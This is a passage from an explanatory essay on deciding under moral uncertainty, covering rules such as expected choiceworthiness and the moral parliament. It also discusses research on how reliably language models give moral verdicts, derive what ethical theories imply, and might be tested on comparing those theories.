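But its recommendation can depend on how finely someone divides a moral view into separate theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who is choosing between a larger total benefit and a slightly smaller one that people would share more equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total. She also has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of the view that benefits to the worse off matter more, which differ over how much more. All 98 favour the more equal distribution, but utilitarianism is the single theory she finds most likely, so under the rule she should choose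 the larger total.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend the rule. They propose counting two theories as one if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they differ. This makes the counting less arbitrary, but it doesn't help Tracy, because her 98 versions differ in some rare cases.

Under another rule, My Favourite Option, people should do whatever is most likely to be permissible. Under this rule, Tracy should choose the equal distribution, however many versions she distinguishes. Nora should still keep her promise, because the rule doesn't take into account how much is at stake.

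MacAskill and colleagues test both rules on Susan, who has three ways to use a medicine and is evenly divided over whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. The first option is permissible if the chimpanzee's welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and the reverse is true of the third. The second is slightly wrong either way. Both rules allow Susan to choose the first or third option but not the second, even though only the second avoids any risk of doing something extremely wrong.

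### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues defend a rule that takes the stakes into account. A theory's choiceworthiness for an option is how strongly it favours that option. To find the expected choiceworthiness, Nora multiplies each theory's figure by her credence in the theory and adds the results. If driving counts as 0 on both theories, keeping her promise has an expected choiceworthiness of

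0.913 × 1 + 0.087 × (−20) = −0.83

She should therefore break her promise, although she is 91% confident that she ought to keep it. Keeping the promise is worth 21 units if B is true and nothing if A is, so its expected worth is about 19.2 units, slightly less than the good she could do by driving. She should keep it only if her credence in B is above 20/21, or about 95%.

The best argument for the rule is that people already treat uncertainty about facts this way. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who thinks it wrong to eat anything that is a person and is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her uncertainty is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If different rules applied to the two kinds of uncertainty, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which seems absurd.

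Critics object that the rule demands too much. Most people have at least some credence in Singer's view that we must give away much of our income to save distant children. Nearly everyone agrees that giving this much is permissible, so under the rule, even a small credence in Singer's view might seem enough to require it.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that people should also give some credence to the view that they have more reason to spend the money on themselves. At the time, they put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. They think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. By this rough estimate, someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's view should give, and someone with less than 1% may keep the money. The rule alone doesn't determine whether someone should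 give, though 10% is a low threshold for such a large sacrifice.

The rule also fits awkwardly with theories that permit people to do less than the best. Many people think that you may give a kidney to a stranger but don't have to. If giving is more choiceworthy, the rule favours it even for someone who is certain that both options are permissible. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that choosing an option their rule doesn't rank highest might sometimes be rationally permissible, but don't develop an account of when.

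### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote on what the person should do. Nora's parliament has about 91 delegates for B and nine for A. If they always voted by simple majority, B's delegates would never need to compromise. Bostrom therefore suggested that delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

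Suppose Nora also faces a second choice. B's delegates care about it 20 times as much as they do about the fence, while A's care about it only a twentieth as much as they do about the clinic. A's delegates can offer to give way on the second choice if B's give way on the first. B's delegates would lose a 91% chance of a gain of 1 and get an extra 9% chance of a gain of 20, which is worth 1.8. A's delegates would gain much more. Both sides should accept the trade, so Nora should drive to the clinic.

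Each side compares only its own gains and losses, so the bargain doesn't require a common unit. A theory with 1% credence gets only one seat in a hundred, however high the stakes are according to that theory. But the result depends on what else the delegates can trade. If the fence is the only issue, A's delegates have nothing to offer and Nora should keep her promise. Supporters of the parliament also haven't agreed on how the bargaining should work, and different procedures can lead to different decisions.

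### Comparing units across theories

A and B share a unit because both assign the same value to the good the trip to the clinic would do and differ only over the promise. A Kantian theory may share no unit with A. Even if it specifies how much worse one wrong is than another, multiplying all its numbers by 10 would leave its verdicts and those comparisons unchanged, so the theory doesn't determine which set of numbers to compare with A's.

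The choice can reverse the decision. If one of A's units were worth only half of one of B's, A would count 10 against keeping the promise instead of 20. The expected choiceworthiness would be about +0.04, so Nora should keep her promise.

A belief that two theories share can sometimes provide a common scale for them. Someone who comes to think a chimpanzee's pain matters as much as a person's needn't think human pain matters any less, so human pain can serve as the unit for both the old view and the new one. When two theories share no such belief, MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling each theory's scores for the available options so that both sets have the same variance, a measure of spread. This is meant to give each theory equal influence before credences are applied.

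| What Nora does | Score according to A | Score according to B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her promise | −20 | 1 |
| Drives to the clinic | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at home | −20 | −20 |

Suppose we couldn't compare A's units with B's, and rescaled each theory's scores instead. If Nora can only paint or drive, rescaling makes the gap between the two options the same size on both theories. She should then follow the more probable theory, as she should whenever there are only two options, and keep her promise to paint. But if she could also stay at home and help nobody, B's scores would be much more spread out, so rescaling would shrink B's gap of 1 between painting and driving. Adding this option means Nora should drive, even though neither theory recommends staying at home.

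MacAskill and colleagues accept that their approach can produce inconsistent rankings across different choices. This is a serious drawback, but My Favourite Option avoids it here only by ignoring the size of the gaps.

Some theories rank options but don't specify how much better one is than another. For these, MacAskill and colleagues use a voting method called the Borda rule, which scores an option by how many others it beats and how many beat it. They then weight each theory's scores by the credence assigned to that theory.

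### Theories with enormous stakes

Even with a common unit, an improbable theory can dominate the calculation. Suppose Nora has a one-in-a-million credence in a theory on which breaking a promise is 10 million units worse than keeping it. That theory adds 10 units in favour of keeping her promise, which outweighs everything else in her decision.

Infinite stakes create a worse problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save several lives by telling a lie but has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness seems to forbid the lie. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting those people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have infinitely bad possible results, so the rule can't rank them, and the same would be true of every decision anyone makes.

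One reply is that this difficulty isn't unique to ethics, since someone who gives a tiny credence to an infinitely good heaven faces it too when deciding whether to go to church. That is a fair defence of treating moral and factual uncertainty alike, but it doesn't settle what Doug should do.

Another reply is to treat the theory that forbids lying as only a ranking of options, with no infinite quantity to add. Or Doug could assume that both theories agree on how bad a lie is, rather than on how good it is to save a life. Saving lives would then be infinitely less important on the theory that forbids lying than on the other, and the lie would no longer carry an infinite penalty. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this comparison seems less natural, and suggest dividing one's credence between the two ways of comparing the theories.

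Philosophers could also put an upper limit on how much can be at stake. Beckstead argues that someone near the limit will then give up enormous possible gains to avoid slight risks. Without a limit, people must prefer tiny chances of enormous benefits to near certainty of excellent ones. The only way to avoid both results is to rank options in a circle, so that each is better than the next and the last is better than the first. For practical purposes, Beckstead advises using whichever approach gives plausible results in the case at hand, though he doesn't claim that this is ultimately correct.

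### Whether moral uncertainty matters

Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman deny that moral uncertainty affects what people ought to do in this way. On their view, Nora ought to do what the true moral theory requires given the facts she has, regardless of her credences in the theories. If B is true, she ought to keep her promise even if she doubts B.

This view is attractive when someone has terrible moral beliefs. A slave owner who was certain that slavery was permissible still ought to have freed his slaves. It would be strange if his certainty made keeping them the right choice, even in some special sense of "right". Ignorance of facts seems different, since a doctor who gives a patient poison from a wrongly labelled bottle may have done nothing blameworthy.

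MacAskill and colleagues ask what a rational and morally conscientious person would choose given their beliefs. Suppose every theory you find credible forbids one option and permits another. If you choose the forbidden one, you have decided badly, even if that option happens to be right. Weatherson and Harman could accept that the choice reveals a fault in your character and still deny that you ought to have chosen differently.

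Their view also gives Nora little help, since she doesn't know which theory is true. They can answer that morality needn't always give people advice they can use. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't always give usable advice either, because Nora may be unsure whether to follow that rule or My Favourite Theory. She could also doubt any further rule for choosing between them, so at some point she has to act on a rule she isn't certain of.

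Sophie's case is harder for Weatherson and Harman to answer. They can agree that she should take the risk into account if her doubt about chickens is factual, but they have to say the risk is irrelevant if her doubt is moral, even though she can't tell which kind of doubt she has. They can maintain this if "ought" refers only to what the true theory requires. But Sophie still has to decide what to eat, and she can only base that decision on the credences she has.

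## Having AI systems run the comparison

An AI system could supply verdicts to use as data, work out what each theory implies for thousands of cases, or revise principles and judgments together. A system can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another, so a tester has to check each separately. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, programs that learn to predict text from enormous amounts of human writing. Companies then fine-tune them, training them further on selected examples and ratings so that they behave like helpful assistants.

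### Verdicts from language models

Asking a model about 10,000 cases costs far less than surveying people about them. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the answers of models and people. Its first study gave 22 realistic dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In nine of the dilemmas, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, and the models were more altruistic than the people. In the other 13, a moral rule conflicted with doing more good, and the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break the rule.

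This omission bias could determine the result of a test. In the bystander, footbridge and transplant cases, act utilitarianism always requires the agent to act. A model that leans towards inaction will therefore count against the theory in all three, for reasons unrelated to rights or to using people. A tester who uses model verdicts should include cases in which doing nothing breaks a moral rule, such as one where keeping a promise takes some effort.

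The models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. When the researchers asked about everyday disputes in both forms ("Am I wrong to do this?" and "Am I wrong not to?"), people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average. According to 404 Media, the gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Newer models have similar problems, though not always in the same form. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models in 23 configurations, collecting 1.35 million answers. A model might, for example, endorse the option that does the most good 30% of the time when the question is worded so that "yes" endorses it, and 90% of the time when "no" does. Huang estimates the model's underlying stance by adding the two figures and subtracting 1, which gives 0.2 on a scale from −1 to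 1. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the bias, −0.6, a strong pull towards "no". A tester who used only one wording would conclude that the model usually rejects the option or that it nearly always accepts it, depending on the wording.

Huang also varied which answer came first, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the answer word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the proposition. In an ordinary yes/no question, a bias towards affirming and a bias against the word "yes" can cancel out, so a check that only reverses the question will miss both. All 23 configurations had at least one measurable bias of this kind. Extended reasoning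 reduced some of these biases but not others.

The best remedy was to let the models answer in their own words and have a second model record the decision. Two recording models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers and differed only on whether an answer contained a decision. The recorded decisions also correlated well with numerical ratings that Huang collected separately (median *r* = 0.87). So a tester can get fairly stable verdicts from current models on short, familiar dilemmas.

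Longer stories are harder. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models assign blame in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When given the same text again, the models changed their verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, but retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Changing the instructions had the largest effect. A model gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions in only 35.7% of cases. There were five possible verdicts, so some of these changes are small, such as from "nobody is at fault" to "the other person is at fault".

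Comparisons between models and people also depend on details of the prompt. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) put Moral Machine dilemmas to models in several languages and reports that their preferences differed from people's, sometimes very strongly, and varied with the language. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could greatly alter a model's answers. They concluded that earlier findings about how models' moral judgments compare with people's do not stand.

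### Why a model is not another witness

Even if a model's verdicts were perfectly stable and nearly always matched the human majority, they would add almost nothing to the evidence, because the model learned them from people. Its agreement with human judgments is therefore not independent confirmation of them.

If the majority verdict on a case has a 10% chance of being false, it favours a theory that implies it over one that contradicts it by 9 to 1. A model that has learned to repeat the majority verdict will do so whether the verdict is true or false, so its answer leaves the odds at 9 to 1. A tester who mistook the model for an independent judge with the same error rate would raise the odds to 81 to 1, and one who made the same mistake with ten such models would raise them to more than 30 billion to 1.

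A model that disagrees with the majority is more interesting, but the disagreement may come from its fine-tuning. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 in their fourth study. Dolan reports that the chatbot version had both the omission and yes–no biases, while the version trained only to predict text and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. Efforts to make the model behave well seem to have introduced the biases.

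Language models also undermine tests on held-out cases. Suppose a tester gives a model 15 verdicts on trolley cases, asks it for a principle that fits them, and tests the principle on five more cases. The model's training data very probably included Thomson's essay, the replies to it and many student summaries. Those texts contain the five verdicts and principles that philosophers revised to fit them, so a good score would be accommodation, not prediction. Telling the model to ignore those texts doesn't solve this, because nobody can check that it has done so.

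Using new cases helps if they differ enough from those in the models' training data. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from the first three months of 2025 so that fewer of them would be in that data. A footbridge case that only replaces the trolley with a tram would not be different enough. A stricter solution would be to train a model only on text written before 1930, give it Ross's theory, and see what it predicts about cases that philosophers invented later. That model would have far less text to learn from, so it would probably reason less well.

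Model verdicts are still useful for choosing which cases to survey people about. A tester can use them to search thousands of possible cases for the few where people are likely to disagree or where two theories diverge.

### Working out what each theory implies

Predicting what people will say about a case is a different task from working out what a theory implies about it. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt et al., 2026) defines the first task as estimating how a population's judgments of a question are distributed, and the second as producing a verdict and a valid derivation of it from the theory's principles and the relevant facts. A model can do either without the other. For example, a model that always gives the popular answer about the transplant case will misreport what act utilitarianism implies. Applying act utilitarianism correctly will often produce unpopular answers.

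Several programs score options by more than one theory. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained three small language models, one each on examples labelled "utilitarianism", "deontology" (the ethics of duty) and "virtue". Their program rescales the three sets of scores, gives each theory equal credence, and picks the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. On a test of commonsense verdicts, the combination was right 82.3% of the time and the best single model 77.1%.

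A program that applied act utilitarianism properly would fail some of the questions on that test, so a high score is not evidence that a program derives its judgments correctly from the theory. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the training examples were also poor. For the utilitarian set, online workers had rated how good a situation was for the person described in it, ignoring everyone else. A program trained on such ratings could rate a theft as good because it pleased the thief. Three doctoral students in philosophy judged nearly all of the outputs they assessed to be faithful to the theories, but they saw at most 17 for each theory, and none involved a dilemma.

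Other programs take the theories as given and focus on combining them. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) plans sequences of actions. In its main example, a utilitarian theory favours stealing insulin and an absolutist theory favours waiting. The user can give one theory priority over the other, or rank them equally and let a further procedure decide. *Accounting for Context* (2026) represents a moral outlook as a set of theories with a credence in each, and lets the context shape the credences. That may suit a machine that has to act, but a tester who let the credences vary from case to case would risk overfitting.

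It is best to leave out the combining step when testing theories. The tester needs each theory's verdict separately, because averaging the verdicts can hide a mistake about one theory.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design*, looked for such mistakes within a single theory. They asked three AI models to apply utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics to three versions of the same situation. They then translated the answers into a formal logic with symbols for "obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden", and checked each pair of answers for contradictions. The contradiction rate varied widely with the theory and the situation, and was as high as 78%.

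These models were small and far weaker than the best ones available in 2026. The versions of each situation also differed slightly in moral emphasis, so some apparent contradictions may be correct responses to different questions. Deontology is also a family of theories, so a model that followed Kant in one answer and Ross in the next would contradict itself without misapplying either. Asking what one precisely stated theory implies would remove this last problem.

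Kierans and colleagues point out that there is no shared collection of correct derivations to check a language model's work against, so a tester has to catch errors in other ways. One way is to give the model a smaller part of the task. For act utilitarianism, it could fill in a table of whom each option affects and by how much, and a few lines of ordinary code could add up the columns. Any mistake would then be in the table, where a person can see it.

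Some changes to a case also have predictable effects on a theory's verdict. Swapping the names of the victims should never change act utilitarianism's verdict. Reducing the number of people on the track from five to one should stop the theory from requiring you to push the man. Ross's theory needs a different check because it gives no weights for many conflicts of duty. The correct output is often "undetermined", and a program that returns a confident verdict in those cases has supplied the weights itself.

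Philosophers who accept a theory can derive its verdicts for a random sample of cases without seeing the program's answers. If the program made no errors in 100 sampled cases, the tester can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3%.

Any remaining errors belong in the score. If a verdict in the data is false with probability *e*, and the program misderives the theory's prediction with probability *d*, a true theory will appear to match a yes/no verdict with probability

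(1 − *e*)(1 − *d*) + *ed*

When both rates are 10%, this is 82%, so the tester should score the theories as though the data had an error rate of 18%. The formula holds only if the two kinds of error are independent. They won't be if the program bends theories towards common sense, which would hide the failures that the tester is looking for. It might report, for instance, that act utilitarianism forbids the surgeon to operate because the news would destroy trust in hospitals, even though the case stipulates that nothing else is at stake.

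### Searching for the most coherent set of answers

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) study methods that let a language model improve its answers without being told which are right. The methods look for answers that make each other probable. Applying them to ethics would be a kind of reflective equilibrium, as the paper notes, with a language model in place of the formal model's explicit rules.

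The measure of coherence starts with a list of questions and one answer to each. The model gives the probability of the first answer, then of the second given the first, then of the third given the first two, and so on. The coherence of the whole set is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

coherence = log₂ P(*a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

By the rules of probability, this equals the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers, and the order of the questions makes no difference. (Real language models follow those rules only approximately.)

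Suppose a model gives these probabilities to pairs of answers about the bystander and footbridge cases.

| | You may push the man | You may not push him |
|---|---|---|
| You may turn the trolley | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| You may not turn it | 0 | 0.40 |

When asked about each case alone, the model assigns a probability of 60% to turning the trolley and 70% to not pushing the man. That pair of answers has a joint probability of 0.30 and a coherence of −1.74. Refusing to do either has a joint probability of 0.40 and a coherence of −1.32, so it is the most coherent pair, even though it includes the less probable answer about the trolley.

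Hundreds of questions have too many combinations of answers to compare them all, so Qiu and colleagues use a standard technique called Gibbs sampling. The program picks a question at random, deletes its answer, and draws a new one using the probabilities the model assigns given all the other answers. Then it picks another question and repeats. In the example, if the current answer is that you may not push the man, the program has a 0.40/0.70, or 57%, chance of drawing the answer that you may not turn the trolley.

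A setting called β controls how strongly the draws favour probable answers. When β is 1, the program visits each pair in proportion to its joint probability, so it spends 40% of its time on the most coherent pair. When β is 10, it spends about 90% of its time on that pair. Because the program sometimes accepts a less coherent answer, it can escape dead ends where someone who makes only improvements would get stuck. Under mild conditions it eventually reaches the right proportions, but this may take a very long time, especially when β is high.

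### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's main theorem concerns a learner who knows the true answers to *N* questions and wants to answer the rest. Choosing the set of answers that best fits the known ones risks overfitting, so the learner subtracts a penalty for complexity from each set's fit. A set's complexity is the number of bits needed to describe it, which equals its coherence with the minus sign removed. Answers that follow a pattern to which the model assigns high probability need fewer bits than a list of unrelated, improbable answers.

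The number of bits depends on the prior, the probabilities the model starts with. The theorem gives a lower bound on the learner's accuracy in the worst cases, and shows that this bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a model trained on a vast amount of text is the best available prior. They add that the method with the highest guaranteed accuracy need not work best in practice, and that they have not compared theirs with competing methods.

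A simpler result in the same paper shows how much depends on the prior. If the correct answers take *L* bits to describe, then with 95% probability the learner's accuracy is at least

1 − √((4*L* + 11.5)/*N*)

Suppose the correct answers to several thousand yes/no moral questions take 50 bits to encode, because the model already assigns high probability to nearly all of them. With 1,000 known answers, the formula guarantees 54% accuracy, barely better than tossing a coin. If the correct answers take 500 bits, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. There is also no guarantee with 50 bits and only 200 known answers.

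In ethics, *N* is the number of moral questions whose true answers we already know. If we count it as zero, the theorem guarantees nothing. If we use majority verdicts as the known answers, the theorem is about agreement with the majority, including its mistakes. Using only claims that nobody doubts, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, would violate the theorem's assumption that the known answers are a random sample of all the questions, because it leaves out the disputed ones.

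The paper tested the method on mathematics, where true answers exist. Gibbs sampling raised a small model's accuracy on school problems from about 25% to 36%, and from about 30% to 40% on problems left out of the sampling. Coherence may track truth in mathematics because a wrong method tends to conflict with correct solutions to related problems, whereas a moral prejudice may not conflict with any other moral judgment.

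Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method could settle on answers that are coherent but false. They reply that the prior already contains much knowledge, which makes most false systems improbable, and that people came to see slavery as wrong because it conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. This reply is good for conspiracy theories, which conflict with many recorded facts, but weaker for slavery, because universal human rights are a moral idea and not an observation. A model trained only on the writings of slaveholders might give that idea a low probability and score its rejection as more coherent. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the available evidence can single out one equilibrium.

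The method may work better with some versions of a model than with others. In another of the paper's experiments, coherence tracked independent ratings of answer quality best when the prior came from a model trained only to predict text, and worst when it came from one fine-tuned as a chatbot. The ratings covered only eight models, but the result fits what Cheung and colleagues found about the source of the omission bias.

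### Model training as reflective equilibrium

When companies train models, they already adjust the models' judgments and principles to fit each other. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, compares this with wide reflective equilibrium. Developers start with many human judgments and filter out the bad ones. In Constitutional AI, they also write a list of principles, and the model criticises and revises its own answers to fit them. Developers then test the model for failures and train it again.

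Brophy also identifies the main difference, which is that a firm judgment can overturn a principle in reflective equilibrium, but in Constitutional AI the principles stay fixed while the answers change. Brophy recommends making the principles revisable and argues that this would better justify the trained model's values.

Revising the principles to fit the ratings would make the process more like the philosophical one, but it would also bring in that method's weaknesses. Coherence can only strengthen judgments that already have some credibility, and developers choose their judgments partly to make a product that customers like. If raters prefer cautious answers, the revised principles may support the omission bias instead of revealing it.

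A different project, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), treats moral change itself as something to predict. It uses language models trained on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first as rough stand-ins for the values of each period. It then tests whether other algorithms can track the changing values, predict the next change, or avoid a feedback loop in which people and AI systems reinforce each other's opinions.

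The prediction task resembles the claim that Bentham anticipated later opinion about animals and homosexuality, but it also lets researchers count failed predictions. However, nine centuries provide only eight changes to learn from. The researchers also made the historical models by training modern ones further on old texts, so later ideas may remain in them. As with Bentham, a correct prediction supports a moral principle only if opinion has moved towards the truth.

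### Proofs and persuasive arguments

AI's success in mathematics doesn't necessarily mean that it could soon settle questions in ethics. In mathematics, an AI system can write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Once people have confirmed that the Lean statement means what they intended, they don't need to trust the model that wrote the proof.

A computer can do part of the comparison between moral theories. If someone states a theory and a case precisely enough, it can check whether the verdict follows from them. But no program can check whether the footbridge verdict is true, whether an exception is ad hoc, or whether one theory explains a verdict better than another.

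Judging the quality of research is a closer parallel to these questions, and AI systems have done much worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that a human would agree 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best result could be close to chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

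A larger judge might not have made this mistake. But the researchers could see the mistake because they knew which solutions were wrong, and in a dispute between moral theories they wouldn't know which theory was wrong. Success on problems with checkable answers therefore doesn't show that an AI system can judge arguments about questions without checkable answers.

### A trial of an AI comparison

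A tester needs problems with known answers to find out whether an AI system can compare moral theories. Nobody can supply these for real moral theories, but the tester can make them up.

For the first part of a trial, someone outside the project writes 40 sets of rules for imaginary societies, using made-up roles and customs so that the AI can't rely on anything it has read. Each set generates 200 verdicts. A script makes 5%, 15% or 25% of them false at random, and in half of the sets it also adds a shared bias, such as reversing every verdict that involves physical contact. The AI receives the verdicts and four candidate theories, one of which generated them. It gives its credence in each theory and lists the verdicts it suspects are false. The AI should do better than guessing, which would pick the right theory about ten times out of 40. It should also do at least as well as a short program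 that applies the scoring rule for fit and complexity, because otherwise the tester could use that program instead.

The other three parts use real theories.

| Part | What the AI does | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Invented rules | Finds the theory behind each set of verdicts | It does worse than the simple scoring program, or is right much less often than its credences imply |
| Derivations | Works out what each real theory implies for 300 new cases | Supporters of the theory, working blind, find errors in more than 3 of 100 sampled cases |
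| New human verdicts | Builds the best moral model it can and records its predictions before anyone is surveyed | It predicts 1,000 people's answers no better than a simple model or a group of ethicists |
| Disguised theories | Repeats the comparison with theories unnamed, their order changed and, in some runs, the disputed verdicts reversed | The ranking changes with the order, or stays the same when the verdicts are reversed |

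The last part tests whether the AI is using the data. Suppose it ranks Ross's theory above act utilitarianism, citing the verdicts on promises and transplants. If the tester secretly reverses those verdicts, act utilitarianism should rank higher. An AI that still prefers Ross is probably relying on what philosophers have written about the two theories.

The tester should publish the thresholds before the trial and run every part on several models, with the questions worded in several ways. An AI that passes only the derivation part can still work out predictions for people to score. An AI that fails the part with disguised theories should not rank real ones, even if its reasons sound persuasive.
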